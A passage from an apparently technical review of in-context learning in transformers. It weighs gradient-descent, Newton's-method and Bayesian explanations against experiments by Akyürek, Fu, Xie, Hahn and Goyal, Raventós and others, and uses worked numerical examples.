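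Akyürek and colleagues then varied the depth, again without noise. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with 2 to 4 layers were closest to ridge regression, and models with 8 or more layers were closest to least squares. They describe these as phases in which the network runs different algorithms. However, the only gradient methods among their reference predictors were one full-batch step and one pass of single-example steps. A three-layer network that took three full-batch steps would match none of the predictors exactly and might well be closest to ridge regression, because stopping gradient descent early also keeps the weights small. The middle phase is therefore weak evidence that the network solves ridge regression directly.

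The width results are evidence in particular against the ridge construction, which needs vectors whose size grows with the square of the number of input variables. But the trained models came close to ridge regression with vectors of size 16 for 8 variables and 32 for 16 variables.

Akyürek and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to read b and the least squares weights from the activations of a frozen model trained on 4 input variables. The probes recovered b from around layer 7 and the weights from around layer 12. Probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones, so the model does not store these quantities in the simple form that the constructions use. Probes were much worse at recovering b from a control model that had the same task weights for every prompt.

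This order fits any method that first computes b and then solves for w. Gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method all use b, so finding it does not help distinguish between them. Finding w is more informative, because the single-layer construction never stores it. But a probe with a hidden layer can do some of the computation itself, and being able to read a quantity from the activations does not show that the model uses it. A stronger test would be to change the stored value and check whether the prediction changes to match.

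### Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that deep transformers are closer to Newton's method than to gradient descent. The version they used finds the inverse of S by repeatedly improving a guess M:

M_new = 2M − MSM.

The fitted weights are then Mb. On the small prompt, the aim is to find 1/5 without dividing. Starting from a guess of 0.1, the iteration gives:

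| Newton iterations | M | w = 8M | Gradient steps that give the same w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.19922 | 1.59375 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.199997 | 1.59998 | 16 |

The last column shows gradient descent from zero with a learning rate of 0.2. Each gradient step halves the remaining error. Each Newton iteration squares the error, measured as a fraction of the answer, so it falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. So k Newton iterations give exactly the same weights as 2ᵏ gradient steps. This also holds for matrices if the first guess is a multiple of the identity. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of S instead, and the 2ᵏ relation then holds for gradient descent on a slightly different loss.

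Because the weights are identical, no single prediction distinguishes the two methods. They progress at different speeds, however, so Fu and colleagues compared progress from layer to layer. They trained a 12-layer softmax transformer on noiseless problems with 20 input variables and up to 40 examples. They then froze it and fitted a new linear readout to each layer, which gave 12 successive predictions for each prompt. For each layer, they looked for the number of Newton iterations that produced errors most similar to the layer's, and did the same for gradient steps.

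From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer matched about three more Newton iterations than the one before. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. Each Newton iteration doubles the equivalent number of gradient steps, so three iterations multiply it by eight. The last few layers had essentially reached the least-squares solution.

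Ill-conditioned inputs widened the gap between gradient descent and Newton's method. Fu and colleagues gave half of the directions a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1, and rotated the directions at random for every prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer still matched 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as for isotropic inputs.

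Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k Newton iterations, using vectors whose size grows only in proportion to the number of input variables. But the proof does not describe what the trained network does, because 21 iterations would take 29 layers and the network had 12, and because the construction uses a different kind of attention.

They claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. BFGS, another second-order method, also matched the transformer's progress from layer to layer. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of faster iterations that raise the error to the nth power at each step, where Newton's iteration squares it. One step with n = 8 reduces the error as much as three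 Newton iterations, so a layer that matches three iterations might be running a different method. Giannou and colleagues also found that trained transformers outperformed Newton's method in the early layers on logistic regression.

The architecture also matters. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one token at a time, on the same task. Its error stayed at about that of five Newton iterations, and it fitted recent examples better than early ones. They suggest that its limited memory forces it to learn from examples roughly one by one, while attention gives a transformer access to all of them.

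### How far the term "gradient descent" stretches

A defender of the gradient-descent account could reply that Newton's method is gradient descent with a good preconditioner. One preconditioned step from zero gives w = Pb, where P is the preconditioner. Setting P = S⁻¹ gives least squares, and P = (S + ρI)⁻¹ gives ridge regression. But if the definition of gradient descent allows any P, including one that the network computes from the prompt, then every serious candidate is gradient descent and no experiment on linear regression could count against the account.

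The account is testable if P must be the same for every prompt, but the results depend on the training data. Ahn and colleagues kept the input covariance fixed within each training run, which let the network store the inverse covariance in its weights. Fu and colleagues rotated the inputs differently for each prompt, so no fixed matrix could suit them all, but the transformer still handled the task. They also point out that even on well-conditioned problems, gradient descent with a fixed preconditioner reduces the error by only a roughly constant factor per step, while the transformer's error fell faster.

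GD++ is a borderline case. Its γ is fixed, but it transforms the inputs using the S of the current prompt. After one layer, the new S contains the third power of the original, and after two layers it contains the ninth. Plain gradient descent raises the highest power by only one per step. Fu and colleagues distinguish Newton's method from gradient descent by the exponential growth of these powers, and by that standard GD++ belongs with Newton's method. In a footnote, they cite later work in which a variant of gradient descent mimics Newton's iteration at the same speed, which they take as support for their view. Whether to describe the transformer as running GD++ or Newton's method is therefore largely a question of naming. Plain gradient descent, with or without a fixed preconditioner, describes the 12-layer transformer poorly.

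### When gradient descent gives the posterior mean

For linear tasks with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, there is an exact link between gradient descent and the Bayesian answer. The posterior mean is the ridge solution, which minimises the penalised loss

(1/2N) [Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + ρ‖w‖²], with ρ = σ²/τ².

The gradient of the ridge loss is (1/N) [(S + ρI)w − b], which is zero only at w = (S + ρI)⁻¹b. The loss is bowl-shaped, so gradient descent with a small enough learning rate always converges to this w. On the small prompt, with ρ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.2, w goes from 0 to 0.8, 1.12, 1.25 and 1.30, approaching 4/3. The gradient construction of Akyürek and colleagues already includes the penalty, so a transformer can take these steps.

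Without the penalty, gradient descent converges to the least squares solution but passes near the posterior mean first. With the same learning rate, w goes to 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4, so the posterior mean lies between the second and third steps. In general, k steps recover a fraction 1 − (1 − αλ)ᵏ of the least squares solution in a direction with eigenvalue λ, and ridge regression recovers λ/(λ + ρ). Both fractions are close to 0 for small eigenvalues and close to 1 for large ones. If the steps are very small and descent stops when kα = 1/ρ, the two fractions differ by at most about 0.2. With ρ = 1, for example, they are 0.095 and 0.091 for an eigenvalue of 0.1, and 0.63 and 0.50 for an eigenvalue of 1.

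Early stopping only approximates ridge regression because the equivalent penalty changes with the prompt. Two unpenalised gradient descent steps at a learning rate of 0.2 match a ridge penalty of 1.67 on the small prompt, but 0.33 on the prompt with examples (2, 4) and (2, 3), where S = 8. A Bayesian with a fixed prior and noise level would use the same penalty for both prompts.

The link covers only the posterior mean. The posterior predictive variance on the small prompt, 9 × 1/6 + 1 = 2.5, depends on the same inverse, 1/6, that the Sherman–Morrison formula computes. A network that inverts the matrix therefore already has the inverse needed for the full distribution, while one that only takes gradient steps would need further computation. Unlike training on squared error, training on log loss tests whether a network can produce the full distribution.

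The link also depends on the Gaussian prior, because gradient descent on a penalised loss finds the peak of the posterior rather than its mean. With the earlier prior of two equally likely slopes, 1 and 2, the posterior peaks at w = 2, which gives a prediction of 6, while the posterior mean gives a prediction of 4.87.

### Softmax attention and classification

In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) extended the gradient-descent account to softmax attention on a classification task. Each prompt had 100 unit-length vectors in 5 classes, and a vector's class depended on which of 5 hidden prototype vectors was nearest. They proved that one softmax layer can take a step of kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot product between two inputs with another measure of similarity, in this case one that falls off with distance like a bell curve. Trained layers made predictions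 very similar to this rule's and adjusted the width of the bell curve to the task.

The softmax also divides by the total similarity between the query and the examples. Dragutinović and colleagues treat this as a learning rate that adapts to the context, getting smaller when many examples lie near the query. But if the learning rate depends on the query, each query gets its own fitted model. The layer's output is more simply described as a weighted vote, a well-known method in which examples near the query count for more, so the term "gradient descent" adds little for this layer. Some of the layers they trained did the reverse, attending to the most distant examples and ruling out those examples' labels.

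Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, found a closer correspondence for several softmax layers. They label each input +1 or −1, multiply it by its label to get a vector zᵢ, and keep the current weights θ in a separate token. The loss is the average of exp(−θ·zᵢ). Dividing its gradient by the loss itself gives

−Σᵢ zᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ·zⱼ),

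which is a softmax-weighted sum of the zᵢ. So a softmax attention layer can perform one step of this normalised gradient descent exactly, and L layers can perform L steps.

Zhang and Cao also trained a single layer to imitate a plain gradient step, and it learned the normalised step instead. They take this as a sign that transformers can discover algorithms other than the one they are trained to copy. A simpler explanation is that softmax weights always add up to one, so a layer of this form cannot leave out the normalisation.

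As layers are added, θ turns towards the maximum-margin classifier, the direction that keeps the closest example as far as possible from the boundary. Gradient descent and Bayesian inference therefore lead to different predictions in this task, even in the limit of many layers. Suppose the examples are z₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ = (0, 3), and every direction is equally likely beforehand. All directions between 0° and 90° classify both examples correctly, so the Bayesian prediction follows the middle one, 45°. The maximum-margin direction is about 18°, because it also depends on the lengths of the vectors. In penalised Gaussian regression, by contrast, more gradient steps bring the prediction closer to the posterior mean. Zhang and Cao trained their layer to copy a gradient step rather than to predict labels, so the training did not push it towards the Bayesian answer.

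### Outside the training range

An algorithm such as least squares works as well on large numbers as on small ones. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, tested whether transformers do too. They trained more than 30 small transformers, most with softmax attention, on noiseless functions f(x) = ax + b. In the main experiment, they drew a, b and x from a standard normal distribution during training, then drew a and b from wider distributions at test time. The table gives the mean squared error for different standard deviations of a and b.

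| Method | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer transformer | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| Average of the 3 nearest examples | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 4.01 |
| Always answering zero | 2.2 | 19.2 | 52.2 | 199.3 |

Least squares would make no error in any column, since two noiseless examples determine a and b. The transformer was nearly perfect in its training range, but at a standard deviation of 10 it did far worse than averaging the three nearest examples. Its predictions levelled off at what Naim and colleagues call boundary values, often close to the largest and smallest outputs seen in training. Training on a wider range improved performance on large values but made it less precise on small ones.

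Naim and colleagues conclude that their models do not use linear regression or any similar algorithm. Their results rule out an exact implementation. They are equally strong evidence against exact Bayesian inference, because the posterior mean under the training prior would also be perfect with noiseless examples. But if a network ran either method using multiplications that are accurate only for numbers of the size found in its training data, it would fail in much the same way. Linear attention avoids part of this problem, because in the gradient-descent and GD++ constructions, multiplying every output in the prompt by ten multiplies the prediction by ten. This scaling is not guaranteed in softmax transformers with feed-forward layers, so a close match to least squares or Newton's method on prompts like those in training is evidence only about such prompts.

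## A language model trained on documents with hidden topics

A language model trains on ordinary documents, whereas the regression transformers trained on prompts. Xie and colleagues built a simplified model of text in which in-context learning emerges from training on documents alone. In this model, inferring what kind of document a text is helps to predict its next word, and the same inference identifies the task behind a prompt.

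### Documents and prompts in the simplified model

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence from a state that nobody observes. At each step the state changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and the new state emits a symbol. In a short biography, the state might move from name to nationality to occupation and emit "Albert Einstein", "German" and "physicist".

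In the model of Xie and colleagues, every document has a latent concept, a hidden variable that stays the same throughout. The concept sets the transition probabilities of the hidden Markov model, so each concept corresponds to a type of document. For instance, biographies might usually move from name to nationality, and sports reports from name to team. Predicting the word after a name therefore requires guessing the concept from the earlier part of the document.

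A prompt is generated by a different process from the training documents. All its examples share one concept, but each starts from a new state, and a delimiter such as a line break separates it from the next. Every example has k tokens, the last of which is the output. The transitions within an example are normal for its type of document, but the jumps between examples are not.

Xie and colleagues assume that the language model has learned the distribution of documents exactly. The model's prediction is then the true conditional distribution of the next token given the prompt, so they can analyse that distribution without looking at a network.

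### How the examples select a concept

Write θ for a concept, θ* for the concept behind the prompt, S for the n examples and x for the query. The posterior predictive averages the predictions of all the concepts, each weighted by its posterior probability p(θ | S, x). By Bayes' rule, the weight of any other concept relative to the right one is

p(θ | S, x) / p(θ* | S, x) = [p(θ) / p(θ*)] · exp(n · r(θ)),

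where

r(θ) = (1/n) log [p(S, x | θ) / p(S, x | θ*)]

is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r(θ) approaches a negative number as examples accumulate, the exponential drives the weight of θ to zero. If this happens for every concept except θ*, only one term of the average survives, and the model predicts as if it had known the concept from the start. The examples teach it no new concept. They only move weight between concepts it already has.

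Suppose there are two concepts, and the prior odds are 100 to 1 against the right one. The right concept gives the expected output a probability of 0.8, and the other gives it 0.2. Each example with the expected output then multiplies the odds in favor of the right concept by 4.

| Examples | Odds for the right concept | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of the expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
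| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 2.56 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 10.24 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 40.96 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The first two examples hardly change the prediction, and the next three produce most of the change. A sudden rise in accuracy therefore doesn't imply a sudden change in mechanism, because the odds in favour of the right concept grow by the same factor with each example. An unfavourable prior also has little effect. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, the right concept would become the most probable after seven examples instead of four.

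### When the evidence outweighs the unnatural format

The table treats the examples as independent, but under the distribution of documents they are not, because the hidden state carries over from one example to the next. Xie and colleagues deal with this through the delimiter. They assume that only certain hidden states emit it, and they limit how much more likely it can be under one concept than another. The likelihood of the whole prompt then splits into a product over examples, with a bounded error for each. As the number of examples grows, the limit of r(θ) is less than

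−Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) + ε_start + ε_delim.

KLⱼ measures how well the jth token of an example separates the prompt's concept from θ, on average, given the tokens before it. The two error terms come from the format of prompts: ε_start allows for examples that begin in unusual states, and ε_delim for the transitions around delimiters. The distinguishability condition is that for every θ other than θ*,

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim, with j running from 1 to k.

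Each example must provide more information about the concept than the unnatural format can remove. Under this condition and some regularity assumptions, Xie and colleagues proved that the model's most likely output converges to the best possible answer as the number of examples goes to infinity, but they proved nothing about how quickly it converges.

The condition is needed because the breaks between examples can favor the wrong concept. In the worked example, if the breaks are twice as likely under the rival concept, each example multiplies the odds of the right concept by 2 instead of 4, and the right concept needs seven examples to take the lead. If the breaks are five times as likely under the rival, the factor is 0.8, and every further example makes the right concept less probable. A break that is equally unlikely under both concepts doesn't change the odds, so a prompt can be extremely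 rare as text without misleading the inference.

The formal condition is stricter than necessary for the posterior to favour the right concept, because its error terms cover the worst case. For example, ε_start is log(1/c), where c is a lower bound on the starting probability of every hidden state. With 100 hidden states, c is at most 1/100, so ε_start is at least 4.6. Each example must then favour the right concept by a factor of more than 100 on average to outweigh that term alone.

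Longer examples help because they add terms to the sum while the errors stay fixed. The extra tokens can belong to the input, so inputs provide evidence beyond their pairing with outputs. If concepts vary continuously, some are so close to θ* that the condition fails for them, but they also make similar predictions. Xie and colleagues proved that the excess error in this case shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. The theorem takes the number of examples to infinity, and the remaining error depends on their length, although Mao and colleagues describe the guarantee as improvement with more examples.

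### Experiments on artificial documents

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues created a dataset called GINC (Generative IN-Context learning dataset). Each hidden state combines an entity, such as a person, with a property, such as nationality. A table of 10 entities by 10 properties determines which token the state emits. The entity stays the same for at least 90% of steps, while the property changes according to the concept. Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents of 10,240 tokens each from five equally likely concepts.

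The researchers trained transformers with 4, 12 and 16 layers, and an LSTM with 6 layers, to predict the next token. The test prompts had 0 to 64 examples, each 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens long. The correct answer was always the most likely final token under the prompt's concept, so a perfect score was possible. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. The table gives the percentage correct with 64 examples of 10 tokens, averaged over five training runs.

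| Network | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer transformer | 60.2 | 67.4 | 92.8 |
| 12-layer transformer | 81.2 | 84.6 | 98.4 |
| 16-layer transformer | 84.7 | 88.7 | 98.1 |
| LSTM | 95.8 | 95.8 | 99.2 |

The network has to infer both the concept and the current hidden state. A larger vocabulary makes this easier because fewer hidden states share a token, so each token reveals more about the current state.

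The effect of model size is harder to interpret. With the smallest vocabulary, the 12- and 16-layer transformers had the same validation loss of 1.33 but different accuracies, and Xie and colleagues suggest that a larger model may learn better in context even when it fits the documents no better. But the 95% intervals of the two accuracies overlap, and with the largest vocabulary the order reverses. Undertraining is a simpler explanation for the 4-layer model's poor result. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* and found that small models in the original setup had not finished training. When they gave every size about the same total computation, models with 4 to 16 layers all reached a validation loss of about 1.33.

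The LSTM is better evidence that loss on documents does not determine performance on prompts. With the smallest vocabulary, its validation loss was 1.35, slightly higher than the larger transformers' losses, but its accuracy on prompts was 11 percentage points above the best of theirs. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM may have done well because its step-by-step updates resemble those of a hidden Markov model.

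Three ablations tested whether the concepts matter. A transformer trained on documents from a single concept did not improve with more examples, which makes sense because it had never needed to infer a concept. A transformer trained on random transitions did not improve either, although its data contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. In-context learning also failed on prompts from five concepts that were absent from training. Making entities less persistent did little harm, except with the smallest vocabulary.

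Models trained on GINC also showed two odd behaviors seen in GPT-3. Reordering the same four examples changed the accuracy of the 4-layer transformer by 10 to 40 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with exact Bayesian inference if order carries no information. In a version of GINC with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, a few examples gave worse results than none, though accuracy could recover with more examples. Xie and colleagues attribute the initial drop to the distracting format of the prompt. Their theory gives a reason to expect this drop, since more predictable documents make the jumps between examples less likely and can raise the error terms.

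They tested the prediction that longer examples improve accuracy on GPT-3, using LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model completes a passage of text. With five examples of 200 to 300 characters, GPT-3 got 69.8% of short test passages right. With five examples of 500 to 600 characters, it got 70.7% right, even though these examples resembled the test passages less. Repeating the five short examples gave 69.6%, so a longer prompt alone did not help, while ten different short examples gave 71.4%. These differences agree with the theory, but they are small, and other accounts could also explain why more text helps.

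Accuracy is also a limited test of the Bayesian account, because many predictors could improve with more examples. Arora and colleagues tested the shape of the improvement. They derived a formula for the probability of the next example after n examples:

[P₊^(Kn+1) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn+1) ρ₋] / [P₊^(Kn) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn) ρ₋].

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior probabilities of the right concept and the competing concepts, P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of an example under each, and K measures how much evidence one example provides. With K = 1 and the numbers from the worked example, the formula gives the last column of that example's table.

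The Bayesian formula fit complete learning curves from GINC about as well as a power law and a logistic curve did. When Arora and colleagues fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula's relative error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve. The fitted priors were also roughly equal across the five concepts, as they were in the training data. These results are moderate evidence that the networks' outputs follow the Bayesian pattern, but not evidence about how the networks produce those outputs.

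### Concepts outside the prior

The theorem assumes that the prompt's concept is one of those that generated the training documents. The model's failure on new concepts fits this assumption, because a Bayesian whose prior covers five concepts can only choose among those five. But the assumption also limits how much in-context learning the theory explains. Garg and colleagues' transformer fitted linear functions it had never seen, and people use language models for tasks that no single type of document contains.

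In *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, Hahn and Goyal (2023) replaced the fixed list of concepts with an open-ended set of tasks built from reusable operations. If documents sometimes mention a country's capital and sometimes convert currencies, a predictor can consider a new combination of these operations as an explanation of a prompt. In their model, a grammar generates documents, and a task's description length is the number of steps the grammar needs to express it. Tasks with longer descriptions can have lower prior probabilities, but never zero. They proved that the total number of errors an ideal predictor makes as examples accumulate is at most proportional to the task's description length plus the length needed to describe repetition.

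The repetition term points to an easily missed assumption in the work of Xie and colleagues, that training documents apply one operation to several things in a row, as prompts do. A predictor will expect this pattern to continue in a prompt only if documents contain it too. Hahn and Goyal note that the hidden Markov models produce this pattern by keeping a document within one concept while it moves between entities, as if biographies of different people followed one another in the training text. GINC documents are therefore more like prompts than they first appear.

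Hahn and Goyal also trained transformers with up to 85 million parameters on several kinds of artificial documents about a world of 30 objects and 10 random functions. Models trained on a close copy of GINC, with five hidden Markov models, could not solve the test tasks. Models trained on lists of inputs and outputs could only apply a single function. Models trained on documents generated by small random programs were nearly perfect at applying functions and at other simple tasks, and above chance at classifying examples into two groups. They could also combine two functions that had never appeared in the same program.

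These results show that a transformer can infer tasks outside a fixed list if its training data reuses the same parts in many combinations. But the programs contained an explicit loop that applied an operation to ten objects, so the documents contained a lot of prompt-like repetition. Hahn and Goyal acknowledge that their documents are more repetitive than natural text. The experiment does not establish how much of this structure natural text provides.

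### Finite prompts and imperfect training

Xie and colleagues' main theorem covers only infinitely many examples, but a simple argument gives a bound for any number. The probability of the observed outputs is a sum over concepts, so it is at least as large as the term for the right one:

Σ_θ p(θ) p(outputs | θ) ≥ p(θ*) p(outputs | θ*).

Taking logarithms shows that a Bayesian predictor's total log loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the concept by at most log(1/p(θ*)). In the worked example, the prior probability is 1/101, so the total excess is at most 4.62 however long the prompt is. The first six predictions account for 4.59 of this excess.

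Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (a different group from Zhang, Frei and Bartlett), use this bound to show that the average excess falls in proportion to 1/n. They call the procedure Bayesian model averaging, another name for computing the posterior predictive. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, reached a similar result for documents generated by a mixture of N transformers. They split the loss into an unavoidable part, a part due to limited training data, and a part due to uncertainty about the current document. The last part is at most log(N) divided by the length of the prompt. If N is a million, the limit is 13.8 in total, or 0.014 per token over 1,000 tokens, which helps to explain how a short prompt can be enough.

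Jeon and colleagues' bound holds for hidden Markov models and for much more general processes. But they treat the prompt as another document from the same source as the training documents, so the mismatch that Xie and colleagues worked to overcome does not arise.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, kept the mismatch between prompts and training documents, and allowed almost any mixture of tasks and a model that has learned the documents only approximately. They proved that the number of examples needed to get close to the best possible accuracy grows only polynomially in quantities such as the length of an example. The guarantee extends to prompts with randomly flipped labels, where the model must identify the task from the rest of the text.

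The proof relies on demanding conditions, however. Every token must have a probability above some constant c₂ in every context, and a key lemma requires each example to separate the right task from its rivals by more than 8 log(1/c₂). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₂ is below 1/50,000, so the threshold is at least 87, which is a likelihood ratio of about 10³⁷ per example, compared with 4 in the worked example. The proof therefore shows that finite prompts can be enough in principle, but its numbers do not apply to short classification examples.

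The assumption about training is also strong, because the model's error must be small after every possible sequence of tokens. Zhang and colleagues call this unrealistic and instead bound the average error over the training distribution. To extend that bound to prompts, they assume that no prompt is more than κ times as frequent in use as in training. The resulting bound weakens as κ grows. For the unnatural prompts that Xie and colleagues had in mind, κ could be enormous, and the bound would guarantee very little. The problem appeared in the experiments with LSTMs and transformers on GINC, where networks with nearly equal loss on documents differed widely on prompts.

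### How a network could compute the posterior

Xie and colleagues' theorem concerns the distribution of documents, so it applies to any network that fits this distribution, whatever computation the network uses. The calculation can be a simple sum, in which the log odds of the right concept equal the prior log odds plus one term for each example. In the worked example, the prior log odds are −4.6 and each term is 1.39. Attention can compute sums over examples, but the GINC experiments did not test whether the trained networks keep such a running total.

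Zhang and colleagues connect attention to Bayesian averaging in one special case, where the output is a linear function of transformed inputs and both the noise and the prior are Gaussian. The posterior mean is then ridge regression on the transformed inputs. They write it as a variant of attention,

Vᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ g,

where V holds the example values, G the similarities between examples, g the similarities between the examples and the query, and λ a penalty. Ordinary softmax attention also averages values by similarity, but it does not invert a matrix. Zhang and colleagues state that the two agree up to a constant factor for infinitely long prompts, provided that the examples are independent, all vectors have unit length and similarity falls off like a bell curve.

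A single layer of softmax attention can differ greatly from the Bayesian variant on short prompts, where the prior has the most influence. Given one example, softmax attention puts all its weight on that example and returns its value whatever the query is. The Bayesian variant multiplies that value by s/(1 + λ), where s is the similarity between the example and the query. With λ = 1, it returns half the value when the two inputs are identical and almost zero when they are far apart.

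## Transformers trained on a limited set of regression tasks

Xie and colleagues trained networks on five concepts, and these networks failed on new concepts. The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained on some 32 million functions could fit new functions. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks between such extremes. When that number is limited, the prior could cover either the training tasks alone or the whole family they came from, and the two priors lead to different predictions.

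### The memorising and generalising predictors

In the main experiment by Raventós and colleagues, a task is a vector w of 8 weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. They drew a list of M tasks before training and kept it fixed. For each training prompt, they picked a task from the list at random and generated up to 16 examples with new inputs and new noise of variance 0.25. The transformer was therefore trained on the same tasks repeatedly, but each time with a new prompt. They tested it on both the listed tasks and new tasks from the normal distribution.

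The lowest possible training loss belongs to the posterior mean under a prior that gives each listed task a probability of 1/M. This memorising predictor uses the weights

w_mem = Σₘ pₘwₘ, with pₘ ∝ exp(−(1/2σ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ − wₘ·xᵢ)²),

where σ² is the noise variance and the pₘ add up to one. The better a listed task fits the examples, the more it counts. The generalising predictor has the whole normal distribution as its prior, which makes it ridge regression:

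w_ridge = (S + σ²I)⁻¹b,

where S and b summarise the prompt examples, as before. The list does not appear in this formula.

Suppose that the list contains only w = 1 and w = 2, and the noise variance is 1. On the small prompt, the memorising predictor gives the earlier answer of 4.87, and ridge regression gives 4.0. Suppose next that the prompt comes from the unlisted task w = −1, with examples (1, −1) and (2, −2) and query x = 3. The right answer is −3. The total squared error is 20 under w = 1 and 45 under w = 2, so the memorising predictor puts nearly all the weight on w = 1 and gives 3, which has the wrong sign. Ridge regression gives −2.5. More examples help only ridge regression. If the prompt repeats the same two examples ten times, ridge regression gives −2.94 and the memorising predictor still gives 3.

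The memorising predictor and gradient descent on squared error also give different predictions on the unlisted task. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1/3, starting from the average listed slope of 1.5, gives w = −0.58 and a prediction of −1.75. Further steps bring w closer to −1. A network that behaves like the memorising predictor on such prompts can't be fitting an implicit linear model in this way.

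### How predictions change as the list grows

With up to about 64 (2⁶) training tasks, the transformer's errors closely matched those of the memorising predictor. It did as well as possible on the training tasks but badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, and with 32,768 (2¹⁵) tasks it did as well as ridge on new tasks. Its training loss was then higher than the memorising predictor's, so training had not found the best solution for the training data.

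The memorising predictor also approaches ridge regression as the list fills the space of tasks, but much more slowly than the transformer does. In 8 dimensions, a typical task vector has a length of about 2.8, and the nearest of 32,768 listed tasks is about 0.9 away from a new task. The transformer's success on new tasks therefore can't come from picking the closest task on the list.

With a fixed amount of training, the change looks gradual. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold by enlarging each batch so that the transformer trained on two and four times as many prompts. The extra data made the transformer less like ridge regression when the list had 1,024 to 16,384 (2¹⁴) tasks, but more like it when the list had 32,768 or more, even though each listed task appeared more often in training. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same threshold. They infer that the gradual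 change would become a sharp transition with unlimited data.

Too little training could produce a false threshold, since a network that has not yet memorised a long list of tasks might do so later. But the main transformer trained on 128 million prompts, or about 3,900 for each of 32,768 tasks. Raventós and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer on eight times the usual data, and its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. They then averaged the weights of small transformers trained on finite lists with those of transformers trained on unlimited tasks. When the lists contained about 8,192 tasks or more, the averaged networks had almost no extra training loss, which suggests that both kinds of training found similar solutions.

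### Limited memory is not the whole explanation

A network may generalise simply because its weights can't store a long list of tasks. The comparison of model sizes seems to support this. The main transformer has eight times as many attention and feed-forward weights as the small one, and its threshold is about eight times higher. Making the small transformer deeper or wider also raised its threshold.

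But widening the main transformer had no effect on its threshold. In a larger transformer, Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold rose with the number of dimensions, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. This is further evidence against a simple storage limit, under which the threshold should have fallen, because a task in 32 dimensions takes four times as many numbers to store as a task in 8. With about a million tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension they tried, while the memorising predictor got further from ridge regression as the dimension increased.

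Weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights during training, lowered the threshold and made the transformer match ridge regression less closely on long lists. Raventós and colleagues suggest that ordinary training has a similar built-in tendency, which would explain why the transition happens without weight decay.

A network might also store the list imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each listed task in the prior with a small bell curve around it. In the running example, bell curves of variance 1 around w = 1 and w = 2 change the prediction for the unlisted task from 3 to −1.94, so blurring can help a lot. For each list, they chose the width that worked best on new tasks. With lists of 8,192 or more tasks, the transformer still beat this smoothed predictor.

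They conclude that the transformer is doing something more sophisticated than blurring its training tasks. But the test covers only one kind of blurring. Placing a bell curve of variance ε² around every task gives the whole prior a variance of about 1 + ε² in each direction, which is too wide. If the centres also moved towards zero as the curves widened, the family of priors would range from the memorising predictor to ridge regression, and one of them might match the transformer.

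### In what sense the transformer is "non-Bayesian"

Raventós and colleagues call the transformer's behaviour non-Bayesian in their title, and specify in the text that above 64 tasks it is non-Bayesian "with respect to the pretraining task distribution". They also describe ridge regression as the Bayesian estimator under a normal prior. They found that the transformer matches the posterior for the family the training tasks came from, rather than the posterior for the training tasks themselves.

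This result counts against the version of the Bayesian account that follows from minimising the training loss. In that version the training distribution is the prior, so a well-trained network should match the memorising predictor for a list of any length, but networks trained on long lists do not match it.

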